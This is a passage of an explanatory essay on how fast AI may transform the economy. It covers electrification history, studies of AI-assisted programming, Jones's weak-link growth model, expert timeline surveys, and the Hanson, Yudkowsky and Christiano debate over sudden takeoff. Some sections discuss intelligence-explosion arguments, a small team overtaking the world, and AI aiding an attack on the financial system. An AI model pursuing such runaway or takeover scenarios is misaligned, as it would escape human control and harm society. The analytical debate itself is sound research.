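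A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a system of shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that it didn't pay to scrap plants that still worked. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, a system called unit drive that spread in the 1920s. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930 and finds that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same equipment and workers.

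Productivity in American manufacturing grew markedly faster after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Gavin Wright, reports that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches between the 1910s and the 1920s. David and Wright do not think technology alone explains this, since electric motors had been on sale for decades.

Computers raised productivity after a similar delay, but by less. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, even though computing became vastly cheaper. That growth rate roughly doubled for about a decade after 1995 and then fell back.

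In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it by only 2.7 in 50 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that the economy may have needed new technologies such as electricity, antibiotics and computers just to keep growing at 2%.

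But a steady national average can hide much disruption. Typists and lift operators nearly disappeared during those 150 years without a visible change in the growth rate.

### Adoption and jobs so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from about one in ten to more than one in six. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording rather than new adoption, because a bakery that used AI only for advertising now counted.

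The best-known evidence on jobs comes from a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers by age and by how much of their job AI can do. Employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same jobs did better. By the August 2026 update, employment in the young, exposed group was 19% below that of its peers, but the study found no widespread displacement of workers.

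Remote work could produce much the same pattern. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on computers, so they were also the easiest to move out of offices after 2020. A firm whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners harder to train and hire fewer of them. Comparing exposed jobs that stayed in offices with those that went remote would help separate the two explanations. If young workers did equally badly in both, AI would be the more likely cause.

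Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that official statistics show no large fall in work for translators, customer service agents or programmers. He accepts that junior staff in jobs exposed to AI have fared somewhat worse, though economists still disagree about how much of this the pandemic caused. He thinks people who expect mass unemployment confuse a job with the part of it that is easiest to automate. Radiologists, for example, spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans.

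### Far more code, slightly more software

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a control group from the same year would have included people who were using AI privately.

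The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete a task alone. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
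| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage, including when software reaches the public. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and Demirer and his co-authors can't tell which. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

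The newer tools are beginning to help with the later stages too. A model the researchers fitted to the effects of autocomplete, which only helps people write code, greatly underestimated how many more pull requests the agents would produce. The gap between code written and software released may therefore narrow as the tools improve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double each engineer's rate of completed pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

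Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Part of that rise affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first started using AI, and most of the gain built up over months of use.

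Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as a step change, were released during the study period. He and colleagues could not find a separate effect for either. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, the apparent effect was as large as for the real ones. The new models may have helped a great deal, but developers took them up over several months while also using AI more. Even a sudden improvement in the models would therefore have affected the company's output gradually.

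Code review became the next bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded by giving more of the reviewing to AI. Within a year, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

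The effect of AI on programmers is also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) reported that its latest experiment gave an unreliable result because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Developers who expect AI to help them most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied.

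### The weak-link model

Jones attributes the gap between faster tasks and modest growth to weak links. If a product needs every one of its parts, improving the good parts further does little while the weak ones remain. The idea builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Suppose a report requires ten tasks, each of which takes a person an hour. A machine then learns the tasks one at a time and does each a thousand times faster than the person.

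| Tasks the machine does | Time per report | Reports per day, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 5 | 5 hours 18 seconds | 2 |
| 8 | 2 hours 29 seconds | 5 |
| 9 | 1 hour 32 seconds | 10 |
| 10 | 36 seconds | 1,000 |

Gradual automation can end in an abrupt gain in output. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and a machine learns to do them one at a time, each a thousand times faster than before. Automating half the tasks only halves the total time. The first nine together raise output tenfold, and the tenth raises it another hundredfold. Although the machine improved in ten equal steps, the effective number of steps is only about 2.2 when each is weighted by how much it multiplies output.

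How abrupt the disruption is depends on how the machine takes over the last task. If it starts out doing the last of the ten tasks no faster than a person, then halves the time it needs every year, output nearly doubles in each of the first few years. That would be extraordinarily fast growth, but it would come with some warning.

Jones developed a fuller version with Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, ask what happens if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and total output changes by a factor of

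(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

| What machines do infinitely well | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. Demirer and his co-authors estimated a similar value, 0.25, for the link between AI output and human effort in programming, but their estimate covers a single industry. At 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1% larger, and unlimited free thinking would make it only 19% larger.

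That last figure is so low partly because the calculation holds the work on all other tasks fixed. It assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing elsewhere, whereas the person in the ten-hour example spends the freed hours on more reports. If all the displaced resources moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, those tasks would have 50% more resources, and the total gain would be about 78%. Office workers can't become electricians or nurses overnight, so the economy might start near the lower figure and take years to approach the higher one.

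### How gradual automation could end

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business since 1950. Automation helps researchers produce ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%.

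In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows that the model's growth accelerates without limit once machines can do everything.

Growth eventually either explodes or becomes very slow again, depending on whether people must always do the last 3% of tasks. But in the simulation based on American business as a whole, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. If the model is roughly right, we can learn almost nothing from smooth growth today about whether growth will later explode.

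These simulations rely on shaky estimates. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic." If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Errors in these estimates would change the simulated dates but not the general point about weak links.

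Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor credits Jones with taking powerful AI more seriously than many economists do, but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner. So part of this dispute is about how hard automation is, and two people could accept the whole weak-link model and still disagree about growth in 2040.

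In this model, stable employment figures are also poor evidence about the future. While one task in ten still needs a person, that person can produce ten times as many reports, and their skill at it may become more valuable. If customers want ten times as many reports, nobody loses a job. Once a machine can do the last task, employers no longer need the person. Garicano observes that AI has so far assisted workers more than it has replaced them, but we would expect that whether machines can do the last task next year or never.

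The output of a whole economy, like an average test score, combines many separate results, so it would probably rise more smoothly than output in any one trade, unless a machine learned to do the last tasks that still need people in many occupations at once. Many of those tasks are physical, so this would also require a large fleet of capable robots.

Harm from AI can come sooner than growth. Jones notes that a chain breaks if one link breaks, so an AI that excels only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI makes the economy much richer.

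### Will AI need decades too?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan divided the process into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and early adopters learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, jobs and laws adapt. He expects this last stage to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software.

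Narayanan compared companies that promise "drop-in replacements" for human workers to the factory owners who swapped a steam engine for a dynamo and left everything else alone. He said it took 40 years to work out how to organise a factory around electricity. He allowed that this pattern could break in the future, for instance if AI began to improve itself, but he doubted that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

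Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out more of the case Narayanan and Kapoor make in their original essay. Much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, so AI developers can't train on it. Products also fail in ways that only real use reveals. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as with driverless cars, developers have to gain experience with each round of improvements before starting the next.

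*Lab vs. Life* also gives the most important reply, which is that AI might adapt itself to the job. A factory had to change its layout to suit the electric motor because the motor could not learn. A new employee, by contrast, reads the manuals, asks colleagues and fits in with how the firm already works. An AI that could do the same would require much less reorganisation, and the firm could make as many copies as it needed. Even if most firms hesitated, a few that adopted it quickly could take their customers.

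The speed of AI adoption gives this reply some support. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing. Most people also used AI rarely. It took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.1% and 0.9%.

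Programmers use AI much more. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests before June 2025 and about 90% by April 2026. By comparison, electric motors took about two decades to go from 5% to 50% of factory power.

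Spending is a stricter test of adoption than the number of people who have tried a product, because firms seldom keep paying for tools they don't use. The same company's monthly spending on Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about a twentyfold increase in nine months, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is good evidence that customers are adopting AI quickly, but the customers' output can grow much more slowly.

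So AI has spread faster than electricity did, at least among programmers, but gains in output have still depended on people changing how they work. This only partly tests the reply, because these systems could not yet replace whole employees. People still chose the projects, answered for the results and did much of the reviewing. An AI that could also do those things might require little reorganisation. Even then, Garicano points out, a new cancer drug would have to go through years of clinical trials.

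Much of the disruption could also come from new firms rather than existing ones. At the company with the doubling target, AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference. If AI does work best in organisations built around it, new firms would have an advantage because they would not need to reorganise, and the speed of disruption would depend on how quickly customers switched to them.

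## What forecasts and expert surveys say

Output and employment figures can't show whether machines will soon be able to do the last tasks in a job, so people have turned to forecasts. Until its date passes, a forecast is evidence only of what someone believes. After that, comparing it with what happened also tests the reasoning behind it. A few forecasts from this dispute can now be checked in this way.

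### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, which 2,778 people answered. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people would adopt. This definition is stricter than most definitions of human-level AI because it includes physical work.

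The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and heard back from about 10%. The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, thought each outcome had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
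|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. All three revisions made it earlier, which suggests that researchers had been underestimating progress, though three is a small number. The newest answers are from December 2024, after OpenAI's first reasoning models but before GPT-5. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

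The survey also suggests wide uncertainty about timing. In 2023 the combined forecast for every task was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which were four and 24 years away. A constant yearly chance that reaches 10% after four years would reach 50% after about 26, so the combined forecast looks much like Hanson's case of a single lump that could arrive in any year. If the researchers had all instead pictured sixteen equal steps, with none finished and a 50% chance of finishing them all within 24 years, the chance would have reached 10% only after about 17 years.

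The combined forecast would be spread out even if every researcher expected small steps, because it mixes people who expect a short wait with people who expect a long one. The spread therefore doesn't show that researchers expect a jump. As in the model of waiting times, uncertainty about difficulty can produce the same spread as chunkiness.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. If someone gives a 10% chance within ten years and 30% within fifty, the date when the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the curve.

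### Two questions about nearly the same event

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

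AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task, so the two answers are inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the gap between them to wording, but it wrongly describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do *most* human professions as well as a typical person. Under that definition the gap would be fairly reasonable, since machines could do most jobs long before they could do all of them.

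Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider several specific jobs, including one they expect to be among the last automated. They then have a hard case in mind, while people asked about "every task" may not think of one.

Hanson offered a similar explanation in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that people who think about something abstractly trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they may be sure they will have a happy marriage one day but much less sure how next week will go with their current partner. If he is right, the occupation question deserves more trust because it makes people think about details. But the date for occupations has also been less stable. It moved by 48 years between 2022 and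 2023, four times as much as the date for tasks.

Changing the wording therefore shifts the forecasts more than anything that happened in AI between surveys, and either date in the table could be off by several decades. Wording has less effect on the dates by which researchers saw a 10% chance. In 2023, they gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, only ten years apart. Under either wording, they thought there was a real chance of it happening within fifteen years.

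### How soon vastly superhuman machines would follow

In 2022, AI Impacts also asked researchers what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The median researcher also gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30.

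In the same survey, researchers judged how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research, it would speed up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about an even chance". This is hard to reconcile with the low probabilities for the first two years, unless many respondents thought the process would take most of the five years or doubted that it would begin straight away.

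These answers suggest that most researchers expected years or decades between human-level and vastly superhuman machines. However, the periods in these questions start only once machines can do everything, including physical work. AI could take over AI research long before it could install a kitchen, so much of the acceleration might come before the two years begin.

### A panel with a different definition

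The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

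The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports often leave out this condition, but it matters. An 80% chance that AGI comes this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, is only about a 40% chance by 2050. (Multiplying two medians like this gives a rough figure at best.)

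AI Impacts' date of 2042 is earlier, although its definition includes physical work. The two surveys asked different people at different times and worded the question differently, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap. Experts on the institute's panel also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave a chance of about 81% or more that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

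Forecasts can be misreported even when the question is clear. One summary said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The institute corrected the summary after a reader of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%, and so would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid.

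The panel's forecasts of test scores are easier to check than its forecasts of AGI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio adds that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The benchmark results are a reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but they don't show by how much, because benchmark scores have often risen much faster than AI's usefulness at work.

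Expert opinion can also change suddenly while AI improves steadily. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and said making them work would take another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin says in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many other programmers changed their minds at the same time, mostly because of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet that model scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, on Epoch AI's index.

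Wiblin thinks Opus 4.5 made few enough mistakes at each step that programmers could save time by handing it a whole task. This is another example of the all-or-nothing effect. A modest gain in reliability made the tools useful, so people who judged AI by its usefulness saw a jump. A sudden shift in expert forecasts is therefore poor evidence of a sudden advance in the technology.

### Hanson's estimate of 2012

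Hanson had tried to avoid the problems of asking about the distant future by asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5–10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At those rates, the remaining 90–95% would take 180 to 380 years. In 2012 Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at that pace, and perhaps many centuries.

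He defended the method in the AI Impacts interview seven years later. He argued that someone who has spent twenty years on a hard problem knows well everything that still doesn't work, so their sense of past progress is a better guide than a guess about AI in general. But he added that past experience would be relevant only if the problems, tools and incentives stayed much the same.

Progress did not stay at the pace Hanson's 2012 estimate assumed. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that year, and over the following decade neural networks replaced many of the methods his researchers had been judging. At 5–10% every twenty years, the fourteen years since 2012 should have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level AI. That is very hard to reconcile with systems that solve research-level mathematics problems and complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours. The assumed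 pace was far too slow for most work done on a computer. But robots have progressed less, and many experts still expect human-level AI to take decades, so the estimate of a century could still be right.

Hanson's estimate could be wrong by centuries if the rate of progress increased steadily. Suppose a field had covered 7.5% of the distance to human-level ability by 2012 and was moving at 7.5% every twenty years. At a constant rate, the rest would take about 247 years. If the rate doubled every five years, it would take about 26. Neither case requires any single large step, so Hanson could be right that AI advances through many small improvements and still be badly wrong about how long they will take.

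His argument that human-level AI won't arrive surprisingly early is weaker for the same reason, since it also relied on experienced researchers' sense of how far the field had to go. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience in AI who thought the field was almost there.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The sample is small, the definition is much looser than AI Impacts', and anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI could take part. Even so, a reader who trusted researchers' views in 2012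 on how far off AGI was should give some weight to their views now.

In the same poll, 52% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and about 66% thought it existed already or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have given both answers. Those researchers seem to expect AI that is near and depends on a large step, the combination that would give the least warning. Hanson expects AI to be far off and not to depend on a large step.

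### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question on which their theories gave different predictions, and in late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest through 2025.

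In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have four and a half hours to solve three. In July 2025 systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 within the normal time limits, exactly enough for gold. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

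Yudkowsky's forecast of the gold medal was better than Christiano's, but the result is only weak evidence about which theory is right. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result should at least double the odds in favour of his view. If the odds exactly doubled, someone who began undecided would go from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view, while someone who began 90% confident in Christiano's view would still be 82% confident in it. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so a forecast of 50% would have been more accurate than either of theirs.

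The forecast also tested how hard the problem was more directly than how suddenly AI improves. Christiano expected AI to take longer to reach gold, but a score one point below the threshold gave people who followed the contest a year's warning. However, the 2025 systems used a new method. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language for DeepMind's systems, while both winners in 2025 worked in ordinary language. The new method overtook the old one at about the same level of performance, much as transistors overtook vacuum tubes, so the scores rose more smoothly than the methods changed.

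## Reasons AI might break with the history of computing

The Olympiad scores gave people a year's warning, and most other records in computing also rose in visible steps. People who expect a jump can accept this history but argue that human-level AI differs from earlier computing in some way that makes it a poor guide. AI Impacts collected eleven arguments for expecting a large jump around the arrival of human-level AI. It found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

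### A small change to a mind

Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares people with other apes:

1. A chimpanzee's brain follows the same general plan as a human brain, at about a third of the size.
2. The two lines separated six or seven million years ago, which gave evolution time for only a modest number of changes.
3. People nevertheless went to the moon, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks.
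4. A small change to the design of a mind can therefore make an enormous difference to what it achieves, and AI researchers may one day stumble on such a change.

If this is right, smooth progress so far does little to rule out a sudden jump, because every AI system yet built could be on the chimpanzee's side of the gap.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that a small team could find one powerful design and overtake the world. One is that people seem to have beaten other primates mainly through culture, by sharing what they learned, which may have needed only a slight difference in brains. To see how a slight difference could matter, suppose each generation invents ten skills. The stock of skills levels off at about 100 if children learn 90% of what their parents knew, and at about 1,000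 if they learn 99%, though reaching 1,000 takes hundreds of generations. Archaeology fits this account fairly well, since people much like us lived for some 300,000 years but farmed for only the last 12,000 or so.

Language models have had access to human culture from the start, because they learn from human writing. Successive models have become better at using it, as Epoch AI's index shows. So if learning from culture was the threshold that apes failed to cross, AI seems to be crossing it gradually.

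Another of Hanson's reasons now looks weaker. He compared brains to cities and ecosystems, where having many good details matters more than the overall plan, and said that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research. The transformer appeared the following year, and Gundlach later attributed most of the measured gain in training efficiency to it, based on experiments. One reader of the passage also complained that Hanson stated his claims much more firmly than his sources justified, and Muehlhauser agreed.

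Christiano replies to the ape argument that evolution selected apes for survival and social success, not for usefulness. AI Impacts doubts that people are disproportionately better at surviving and succeeding socially than earlier hominids were. Science and engineering were side effects, and jumps are more common in side effects. The Paris Gun, for example, broke the altitude record because its makers wanted range. If a breeder had selected apes for engineering, there would probably have been mediocre ape engineers long before good ones. AI developers do select for usefulness, because customers pay for it.

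This answer is good for abilities that developers measure and sell, but weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to produce. Language models learn by predicting text, so many of their skills start out as side effects, and some of those skills appeared abruptly in the experiments on small models.

Christiano also argues that a crude version of a technology comes first when many people are trying to build it. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone because early aeroplanes were nearly worthless, so few others were working on them. By the time aircraft mattered, a large industry was improving them, and two people could not have leapt ahead of it. The more valuable a goal is, the more people work towards it, and the fewer large, easy discoveries remain.

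Yudkowsky answers that research teams often stop getting better once they have about fifty core members, and that useful predecessors don't always exist, as the nuclear bomb shows. Christiano's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that anyone will find a large advance that everyone else has overlooked, but it doesn't show that intelligence has useful halfway stages. The evidence that such stages exist is that people already use AI that has reached them.

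Some people suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If nobody has found it yet, its discovery could produce a jump. But AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. The algorithm might also be deep learning, and the success of language models has made that more likely. In that case, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which normally brings gradual progress.

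### Abilities that unlock many tasks at once

A jump might also come from abilities that nearly every job requires, such as learning from instructions, noticing mistakes and keeping to a plan. If a machine needs close to human levels of these abilities before it can do any job well, it will fail at nearly all jobs for years and then succeed at many at around the same time.

Whether this happens depends on how much tasks differ in the ability they require. Suppose a shared ability rises steadily from 0 to 100 over ten years, and 1,000 tasks each need a certain level of it. If those levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, AI takes over 100 tasks a year. If they all lie between 90 and 100, AI takes over none for nine years and all 1,000 in the tenth.

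However, partial systems already earn money. The software company with the doubling target greatly increased its spending on an AI tool whose work people still had to check, which would make no sense if AI were useless below the human level. But programming may be unusual, since a computer can test the results and a programmer can fix them. Jobs where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot could still all require AI that is close to the human level.

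AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that thresholds cause jumps in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on making such a gun. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not. The argument is theoretical, but nuclear weapons fit it, since their power per kilogram jumped and there is no sign that their power per dollar did. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is, and nobody knows where it is for AI.

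Human level might be a threshold. People do most of the world's thinking, so a machine slightly better than they are could suddenly be worth far more than one slightly worse. But people's abilities vary widely. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace told Filan that chess programs started at roughly amateur level and took about 50 years to surpass the best players. She said people often claim, without checking past cases, that AI jumps from mediocre to superhuman.

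Chess shows that the range of human ability is wide, but how long AI takes to cross it depends on how fast AI is improving. In mathematics, AI went from scoring one point short of gold at a contest for school students in 2024 to solving research-level problems in 2026. People saw several intermediate stages, but these took about two years in total, compared with about fifty in chess.

The case for a jump in particular skills is stronger. A machine can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts gives the example of a driverless car that notices bicycles much better than any driver. People can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers do with satellite navigation. But even if a program works fifty times faster than a person, its speed saves little time while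 a person has to approve every step. When it no longer needs approval, the whole job speeds up at once.

### Copying a finished design

Copying can make a jump to human-level AI spread faster, but it can't cause one if the previous system was only slightly worse and just as widely copied. Once developers have one human-level AI, they can run many copies, so a company could go from no artificial workers to a million in a week. However, AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy. When a better audio player comes out, everyone can install it the same day, but most people already have one that is nearly as good.

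Brain emulation avoids this objection. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Building one would require a scan of the brain, good models of its cells and a very powerful computer. Engineers would not need to understand how the brain thinks, because they would be copying a design that had already evolved. Grace has argued that copying in this way could turn a small technical advance into a large gain in ability. A scan that misses a few essential details might produce a useless model, while a slightly better scan might produce one that can do a skilled job.

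How much this would matter depends on which of the three technologies comes last. Suppose the scans and cell models are ready first, and the computer for one emulation initially costs a thousand times a worker's wage. If the price of computing halves every two years, the emulation will take 20 years to become as cheap as the worker. The abilities of machines would jump, and then the price would fall predictably over a long period. If scanning comes last, after decades of cheaper computing, the first emulation could cost less than a worker from the day it runs. Outsiders could still follow progress in scanning, much as they could have followed the range of aircraft before the first non-stop Atlantic crossing.

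The main weakness of this argument is that human-level AI may not arrive through emulation, as it does in the world Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes. The technologist J. Storrs Hall, who agrees with Hanson that a sudden takeoff is unlikely, called this one of Hanson's shakier conclusions. AI built from text and practice has since advanced far without any brain scans. The argument is a sound reason to watch scanning technology, but gives little reason to expect a jump from the AI that companies are building now.

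### When AI does the research

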